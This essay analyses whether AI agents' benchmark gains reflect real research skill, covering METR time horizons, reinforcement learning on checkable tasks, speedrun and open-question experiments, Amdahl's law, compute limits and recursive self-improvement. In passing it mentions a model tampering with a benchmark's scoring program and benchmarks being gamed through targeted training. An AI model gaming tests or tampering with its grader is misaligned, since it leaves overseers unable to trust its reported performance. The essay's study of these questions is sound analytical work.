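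The strongest evidence so far of a lasting gap concerns research judgment. In tests that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said that much more work was needed to understand this properly. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers said that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. TechRadar also lists planning experiments and producing reliable results as weaknesses.

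All of this describes how good AI systems are now, and a constant lag would also make them worse at judgment than at coding. To show that the gap persists, METR would have to repeat the same judgment tasks with later models and find little improvement. A score of zero is especially hard to interpret because, if useful designs require several skills at once, models could improve at each skill for a year before producing one.

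Unwritten context, one of the likely causes of the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, could also keep the gap from closing. A model can get better at programming without knowing what a team decided in a meeting.

OpenAI's agents successfully answered 72% of technical questions, and OpenAI reports that its staff find them excellent at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure. The agents can evidently use a company's own knowledge when they can find it. How much of the gap remains may depend on how much teams write down, and companies can have them write down more if that is profitable. An experienced researcher's judgment is much harder to write down, because the researcher may not be able to explain why an idea looks promising.

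Reliability could also limit AI systems for a long time. Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon has stayed four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so there is no sign there that reliability is falling behind. But in OpenAI's data, the fitted ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rose from four in March to eight in October.

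If that change is real, agents are learning to complete longer tasks some of the time without learning to complete short tasks reliably, and forecasts based on the 80% horizon on METR's tasks are too early. But the fit is too weak to establish this, for the reasons above. The change could also come from a more varied set of tasks, since mixing very easy and very hard tasks at every length flattens the curve.

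### What forecasters did in November

The latest forecasts moved in the opposite direction from Naam's argument. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes an update in which AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, in 2027. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The forecasters' largest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. The update came out before Naam's post, so the forecasters weren't responding to him.

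The estimate and Naam's data are compatible. A company can speed up while its agents fail at most long tasks, as long as people can redo or repair the failures with little effort. But if its researchers still choose the tasks and correct the mistakes, the speedup is weak evidence about what AI could do without them. The forecasters' 2027 date requires AI to take over that work too, and Naam's comparison is a reason to doubt that it will happen so soon.

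OpenAI's next reports could help show whether the lag between benchmarks and real work is constant or growing. If the October curve keeps its slope and the time horizon on real tasks keeps pace with a benchmark horizon that doubles every four months, agents should complete about 68% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 57% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own by June 2027. If the real-task horizon doubles only every eight months, the same slope gives about 57% and 46%. An 11-point difference is large enough to notice, but only if OpenAI keeps its method the same and corrects for changes in the tasks that researchers delegate.

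## Does training on checkable coding tasks raise scores more than research skill?

The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work could keep growing because AI companies increasingly train their models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. They do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026 reinforcement learning made up most of the work of Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models.

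### How the training works

Reinforcement learning starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. To train it on coding, a company gives it a repository and a bug report and has it attempt a repair several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program runs the project's tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The company repeats this with many tasks.

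In a common version of the method, the size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same task:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two attempts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Companies therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) described the supply of useful tasks as the main limit on reinforcement learning at the time.

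Coding suits this method well because a company can turn merged pull requests into training tasks, as Jimenez and colleagues did for SWE-bench, and run the tests thousands of times at little cost.

This kind of training is poorly suited to teaching a model to choose research questions, because success takes so long to confirm. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), each attempt to answer one research question lasted up to six days, with a budget of $3,000 for the AI model alone. At that price, eight attempts at each of 1,000 questions could cost $24 million, plus the cost of the experiments and 8,000 expert reviews. If the experts were easily impressed by bad research, the training would reward the model for producing it.

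### How scores can rise faster than skill

Suppose a model's score on a coding benchmark is the sum of points from general skill and points from practice on similar tasks. An old model has 40 points from skill and none from practice. Its successor gains 10 points from skill and 20 from practice, so it scores 70. The score no longer reflects general skill alone, so a forecaster who learned from older models that score equals skill will think skill rose by 30 points, when it rose by 10.

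When training raises scores more than research skill, the gap is harder to detect than other kinds of score inflation. If a model has memorised a benchmark's answers, its score falls on new tasks. If it tampers with the scoring program, reviewers can find the evidence in the records of its runs. But a model that has practised a lot does equally well on new tasks of the same kind without cheating, and its advantage disappears only on work that differs from what it practised.

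*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original collection had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that the topic of each is public. A company that trains its models on those topics, perhaps simply because customers care about them, could raise the models' time horizons without intending to. Solving two more of the 14 tasks would raise the success rate in that range by 14 percentage points.

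The early results of reinforcement learning fit this account. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that when OpenAI used it to turn GPT-4o into o1, the largest gains were in fields with checkable answers. OpenAI's records of real research tasks fit the account less well, since agents succeeded least often on certain kinds of coding and did much better at answering colleagues' technical questions. Evidently, practice on coding benchmarks doesn't prepare a model equally well for all coding, and a model can be useful at other work without such practice.

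### Should the faster trend have faded?

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, so 18 months of gains came from what the company did after pretraining.

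If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, as Kokotajlo thinks likely, a simple calculation suggests that the acceleration should be temporary. OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that such growth couldn't last, because the total computing power for training grew only about fourfold a year. Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold growth a year. If reinforcement learning started at a thousandth of the total, it would use all of it in about 15 months, and after that it could grow no faster than the total.

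Each tenfold increase in computing power tends to raise performance by a similar amount. A thousandfold increase equals three tenfold increases, while a fourfold increase equals about 0.6 of one. Growth in computing power for reinforcement learning would then add only a fifth as much to performance each year as before.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. Using OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that raising a model's score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning, whereas letting the model think for longer achieves the same gain with 100 times as much per answer. He argued that such inefficient training was practical only because companies had started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining,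 a tenfold increase raises the total used for training by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord expected in November 2025 that another jump or two might come after GPT-5 before cheap growth ended. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI objected that he had little data and that companies had probably learned to do reinforcement learning more efficiently since o1 and o3. It also noted that this training lets models do some tasks they could not have done with any amount of extra thinking time.

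So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in the broadest measure, the capabilities index. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI's figures to September 2026. METR's time horizons are too uncertain to add much evidence. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought that the 80% horizons had returned to their earlier, slower growth after o3, but the 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown.

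The predicted slowdown could still come in 2027. But the steady growth suggests that other improvements have made up for any slowing in the growth of computing power for reinforcement learning. More efficient training is one possibility. Another, which SemiAnalysis mentions, is that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining. This doesn't show whether research skill has kept up, because the index consists of benchmarks, and companies can train on many of the skills they test.

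### Does practice on checkable tasks help with other work?

Training on coding tasks may also improve general skill, so it may not fully separate benchmark scores from research skill. Patel and Kourabi mention that o3 can often work out where a photograph was taken, though OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. The model zooms in on details, reasons about them, and does calculations, so skills from other tasks seem to have carried over.

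Large gains in mathematics are weaker evidence of transfer from coding than they may appear. A program can check the answer to a contest problem as easily as it can run a test suite, so companies train models on mathematics directly. In the charts that Ord used, performance on such problems rose from about 26% to 88% during reinforcement learning. This shows that reinforcement learning works where answers can be checked, but not that training on code improved the models' mathematics.

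Unfamiliar puzzles are a better test. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* gives scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software. Practice at repairing code is unlikely to explain gains this large. But a program can also check whether a player has won a game, so companies could have trained their models on similar games.

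Models do worse when they have to learn from their own mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests this with a complex board game. Kirgis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to improve over 30 games, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. Researchers need to learn from their mistakes when their first experiments fail.

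Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that scores on different benchmarks are well correlated, even across subjects, so models that are good at coding are usually good at other tests too. This would be expected if training on coding improved other skills, but also if companies trained each new model on every subject at once. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, only one of them on coding tasks, and compare them on other work.

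### How much can an agent improve training code?

A program can score some kinds of AI research. Anthropic tests its models by having them make a small model's training code run faster, and reports that the average speed-up has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times. The task is clearly AI research and the gain is large, but the original code must have been very inefficient to allow a 52-fold speed-up. The test also runs on ordinary processors instead of the specialised chips that AI companies use for training, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

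The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have already worked on the code for years. In this public contest, contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Some of the ideas are useful elsewhere. For example, many developers have adopted Muon, a training method that a contributor invented for the speedrun.

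METR (2026) used the speedrun to introduce the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the agent is the better value, and with a larger one the human is. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent's expenditure horizon *H* is therefore the budget at which

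improvement in per cent = H / $2,500

Six models each worked alone for up to five days with up to $10,000 to spend, starting from a speedrun record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR repeated the measurements and found that the gains were noise, so their horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record the most, by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. These gains equal one or two typical human contributions. METR puts the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000.

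The speedrun's maintainer considered only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's good enough to merge. GPT-5.5 had found an original way to load data faster, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". But most of the agents' changes were small adjustments to settings, which are less useful for training other models. Some worked only because they were closely fitted to the contest's exact target. The contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power.

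The dollar figures depend heavily on METR's estimate of human costs. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The comparison includes the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, but leaves out the contributors' much smaller spending on computing power. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would make the agents cheaper without raising their final improvement much. METR doesn't know whether the companies had already trained their models on the speedrun.

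#### Newer models

The Decoder notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Prime Intellect, a company that builds AI training infrastructure, has since tried all three on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. It tested 18 models without internet access in 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. The starting code needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

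This is a large improvement within a few months. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that reasoning models struggled to reproduce even known improvements when given detailed hints. The best models are also getting better at something close to research judgment. Prime Intellect found that most models had similar ideas but tested them very differently. Weaker models dropped an idea after one noisy run or because of their own bugs. Stronger ones repeated unclear experiments, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the code had changed.

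No model found a fundamentally new method, however, and the agents had started far behind the human record. They could make a lot of progress by combining ideas like those in published research. This was harder for METR's agents because they started near the record. Human results have also kept improving. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took the record with 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human baseline. The later human claim of 2,600 steps is well ahead of both that and Fable 5's result.

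### Can agents answer an open research question?

In the speedrun, an agent always knows what it has to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions without a fixed measure of success. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model for tables has changed in character. Because the answers were not yet public, the agents could not have learned them in training or found them online.

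Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. It then submitted a paper, and researchers who wrote the original study graded it as if it were a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. But the researchers had to fix a bug in the scaffold and later asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

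The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled what the original authors had tried early in their own work. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too quickly. In the study of tables, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such method could work, a conclusion that one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

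More money or time would probably not have helped much, since both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also had plenty of criticism from the AI reviewers they were required to consult, including another copy of the model, and no review of their drafts recommended acceptance. The agents responded by toning down their claims and adding caveats, but neither started over with a new approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, it made many of the same mistakes. It found better data but used up its budget in just over two days, spending most of it before testing its ideas on a larger scale.

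Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI self-improvement will soon get out of control. They tried to compensate by publishing the reviews and most of the other records. The results are good evidence that agents in mid-2026 were much better at the engineering than at the judgment in these projects. The results don't show that the difference is growing, because nobody gave the same questions to earlier models.

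It is also unclear how much the difference matters for the pace of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that progress at AI companies may depend more on improving well-defined measures, as in the speedrun, than on answering open questions like these. If so, agents could contribute a lot without becoming good at open questions.

Companies may also find ways to train models on open-ended research. The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, though they gave minor problems too much weight. If AI reviewers can reliably distinguish good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts as rewards, just as it uses test results for code. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

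They plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't test Fable 5 properly before because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. Both models did much better than Opus 4.8 on the speedrun. If these models still give up on good ideas after one weak test, that would be much stronger evidence of decoupling than the first two rejections.

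## How much would AI research speed up if only coding were automated?

Kirgis and colleagues' agents were much better at engineering than at judgment. If AI systems kept getting better at coding but at nothing else, people would still have to choose the questions, design the experiments and interpret the results. Research would speed up, but by much less than coding, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

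### Amdahl's law

A project might need 100 hours of a researcher's time, 40 of them for coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes 4 hours and everything else still takes 60. The project then takes 64 hours, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast.

In general, if coding takes a share *p* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the time it took before. The speed-up is therefore

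S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who studied how much faster a program runs when several processors share part of the work.

| Share of time spent coding (*p*) | Coding speed-up (*s*) | Overall speed-up (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | instant | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | instant | 5 |

As coding gets faster, the overall speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − *p*) but can't exceed it. When coding is 40% of the work (*p* = 0.4), an AI system that codes instantly would speed up research only slightly more than one that makes coding ten times faster. Beyond that point, a forecaster would learn almost nothing about the pace of research from further progress on coding benchmarks, unless it also meant progress on the other 60% of the work.

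### How much of AI research is coding?

Estimates of *p* are mostly guesswork. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon paper, uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but he is very unsure of it. One of Owen's interviewees estimated that AI could save 60% of the time, but that included measuring results as well as writing code. If coding were instant, research would be twice as fast with a share of 0.5 and 2.5 times as fast with a share of 0.6.

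The evidence for *s* is slightly better. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The speed-ups on these tasks ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. With *p* at 0.4, the two ends of that range give overall speed-ups of only 1.2 and 1.6 times. Even those may be too high, because the staff presumably used Claude Code most on tasks that suited it.

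### When researchers change how they work

Amdahl's law holds only if every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, a researcher who used to spend two days working out which of five methods was most promising can have an agent implement all five, so the extra code replaces some of her thinking. She can also move to questions that take a lot of code and little other work.

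Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If coding gets 1% cheaper relative to other work, researchers increase the ratio of coding to other work by *σ*%. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements. Above 1 they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. If researchers divide their time in the best way, Kwa's formula for their uplift is

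U = [p × s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

When *σ* is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. When *σ* is 1, the formula is undefined, but its limit is s^p. The table keeps *p* at 0.4, the share before AI.

| *σ* | Uplift if coding is 10 times faster | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | 1.6 | 6% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | no limit |
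| 2 (easy replacement) | 4.6 | 87% | no limit |

The same coding system makes researchers from 1.6 to 4.6 times as productive, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured well. AI companies could narrow this range by recording how their researchers spend their time. If coding has got much faster and now takes little of the day, the other work is probably a bottleneck.

The unlimited gains in the last column shouldn't be taken literally, because they would mean that a company with enough code could do any amount of research with a few minutes of human thought. Code can probably replace some of researchers' other work easily and the rest hardly at all, so *σ* would fall as code became very abundant.

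AI could also speed up the other 60% of the work. If it made coding ten times faster and everything else just 1.3 times faster, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 2.0, more than the 1.7 from instant coding alone.

In economic models, the human share of research often shrinks as AI improves. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research tasks are complements, and each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share that only people can do by a fixed percentage. AI Futures Project describes two older models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, which also divide research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as it improves. If the human-only share fell from 60% to 30%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would double from 1.7 times to 3.3 times.

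Some evidence suggests that AI is moving beyond coding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by people. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

### Experiments also need computing power

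Faster coding does not shorten a training run. Suppose waiting for experiments to finish adds 50 hours to the 100-hour project. Making coding ten times faster would then cut the total from 150 hours to 114, a speed-up of 1.3 times instead of 1.6. A researcher can work on a second project while she waits, but that project needs computing power too.

AI companies already use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls limited compute one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware.

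Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a simple rule for combining the two inputs, which Kwa uses:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same and AI makes researchers 1.6 times as productive, research moves 1.3 times as fast. It moves 1.7 times as fast if they are 2.5 times as productive, and 2.3 times as fast if they are 4.6 times as productive. To double the pace of research, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive.

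The rule assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. If it were 0.5, with the same weights, even unlimited labour would make research only 2.2 times as fast. The elasticity therefore matters at least as much as the exact weights.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips have become cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that can easily replace one with the other should use many more chips per researcher. Labour and compute were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounts for the size of the newest AI models.

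The two results correspond to different views of how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, more or better researchers can get more out of the same chips. If experiments have to be close to the size of the newest models, each one will need more computing power as those models grow, and even clever researchers will run out of chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

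Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r*, the return to research, are also very sensitive to how they treat compute. If *r* is above 1 once AI does all the research, each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. But according to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for compute cuts *r* by about a factor of three. If compute supplies two thirds of the research input, labour supplies only one third, so *r* would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below 1.

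AI agents also need computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share rose from 0.1% to 10%, for example, the company would have about 10% less compute for experiments, and by Greenblatt's rule its research would go about 5% slower than if the same agents used no compute.

Companies could learn much more about this limit by randomly giving some teams extra staff and others extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, labour and compute are strong complements.

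### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

*AI 2027*'s *Takeoff Forecast* describes much larger speed-ups than any of these. It expresses them as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI than with human researchers alone. The multiplier is 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher, and 2,000 for an AI system far better than people at every cognitive task. The forecasters estimated that getting from the first of these systems to the last would take people about 117 years without AI's help or more compute. With the multipliers applied, the estimate falls to a few years at most.

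In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, Steve Newman argued that such large multipliers are possible only if AI speeds up nearly every detail of the work. He gave the example of 200 research activities that each take at least 0.1% of the total time. If AI is superb at 190 of them and no help with the other ten, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time, so research can't go more than 100 times faster. Newman's activities included collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and he expected the list to grow.

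The *AI 2027* forecasters had tried to answer this objection in advance. They imagined AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but can't help run them. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law says they could run at most twice as many, but each experiment would also teach them more, so progress could more than double. Newman accepted that better choices can compensate for some slow steps, but doubted that they could compensate for all of them, since research consists of many different activities and overall progress isn't the product of progress in each.

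Greenblatt replied that the definitions of the milestones already account for the bottlenecks. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the best human researcher's whole job, including the parts that would otherwise hold it up, about 30 times faster. Newman's ten activities would then also go 30 times faster, which raises his limit from 100 to 3,000. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed with Greenblatt and thought their analysis still held, though he stressed how uncertain it was. Newman conceded that his argument had rested mainly on misunderstanding the milestones.

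I think Greenblatt is right about the later milestones, but his reply implies that they are harder to reach. A company would have to build AI that is good at every part of research before it got the 25-fold speed-up, and the AI helping it do so would still have weaknesses. Newman's remaining objection was that this would take longer than the forecasters expected.

The definition doesn't answer Newman's argument in the case of the superhuman coder, which only has to excel at engineering. Greenblatt granted that the argument applies there, although he wasn't sure it would change the overall forecast much. If coding gets 30 times faster, Amdahl's law gives a fivefold speed-up in research only if coding takes up 83% of research time. With an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, a share of 47%, close to Kwa's guess, is enough. If computing power is also limited as in Greenblatt's rule,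 the required share rises to 86%.

A multiplier of 5 is easier to defend if the superhuman coder can also think up and choose experiments, as Lifland and Jurkovic expected. But the multiplier would then estimate the effect of automating more than coding.

Greenblatt thought compute was a more serious limit than Amdahl's law, and pointed out that Newman had hardly mentioned compute. For comparison, he imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than people. He expected that mathematics, which needs no experiments, would then advance more than 1,000 times faster, even though it too consists of many different activities.

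For AI research, he thought much better research taste and perfect implementation could make a fixed amount of compute over 100 times more useful. He reasoned that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best one. This is a guess, and extending it far beyond the best human researchers is speculative. An AI system that only codes would improve only the implementation. It could prevent bugs from ruining experiments and make experiments run more efficiently, but people would still decide which ones should get the compute.

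### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

Kwa's July 2026 model works backwards from a quantity that Anthropic has measured. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024.

An eightfold increase in code could not happen under a strict form of Amdahl's law. If researchers spent half their time coding and coding became instant, they would have twice as much time for everything else, so they could do twice as much research, which would need twice as much code. The increase means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code isn't necessary for research.

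Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as before. If they originally spent half their time coding and the elasticity is 1, their uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other elasticities give almost the same answer.

| *σ* | Coding speed-up needed to explain the extra code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
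| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend little time on it, so they must code extremely fast to produce as much code as they do. That leaves them much more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold, but not when the increase is much larger or smaller.

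The result is far more sensitive to the share of time researchers originally spent coding. With an elasticity of 1, a share of 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 0.7 gives 4.3. Kwa kept the share at 0.5 throughout and said a more thorough analysis should vary it.

When he assumed that AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. His overall estimate for the effect of coding agents is about 2.5. Any help from AI with other work would add to that.

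#### Is the new code worth as much?

AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers submitted between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task with AI as without it. If we take 1.83 as a rough central value, Anthropic's real increase in code output would be 4.4-fold and the uplift would be between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, even though AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025.

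A harder problem is that people may write code they don't really need. METR's staff have used AI to make a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. People might also write more code because it has become fun, in which case the time they spend on it is a poor guide to its value.

Nate Rush, also at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questions which employees the figure covers. Kwa accepts that if most of the extra code came from people who don't do research, the gain for Anthropic's research would be smaller.

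Rush's objection is strong because the number of lines merged doesn't measure how useful they are. Kwa's model still helps rule out extreme views. Nearly all of the additional code would have to be worthless for coding agents not to have made Anthropic's researchers more productive.

#### From uplift to research speed

Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by much less than a factor of 2. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate, because by Greenblatt's rule an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of less than 1.8.

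The survey of Anthropic's staff that gave an average uplift of 4 is harder to reconcile with that statement, since the same rule would turn it into a speed-up of 2.1. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, such an uplift would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Either the staff overestimated their uplift, they meant something weaker by it, or labour matters less to progress than Greenblatt's rule implies.

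AI labour is also only one reason progress can speed up. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by the same rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. Doubling research speed through AI labour would therefore have the same effect as about 17 months of growth in computing power. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. If AI labour were the only cause, that would require an uplift of about 3.5.

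### Could the gains feed on themselves?

A one-time speed-up matters much less than one that keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. More research effort leads to better algorithms, better algorithms make the next model more capable, and a more capable model adds to research effort. Progress accelerates if the increase in effort at the end of this loop is larger than the one that started it:

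(efficiency gained from research effort) × (capability gained from efficiency) × (research effort gained from capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Efficiency here means how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given capability.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, that gain has to raise research effort by at least 1%, which is about 15% more effort for every point on the index.

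The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, as the Anthropic survey suggests, each point added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of roughly 10, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

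Their 9% is probably too high, since they think the staff overestimated their own uplift. It also measures only the gain in people's work, while research effort includes computing power. Applying Greenblatt's rule to the same survey reduces the estimate to about 5%.

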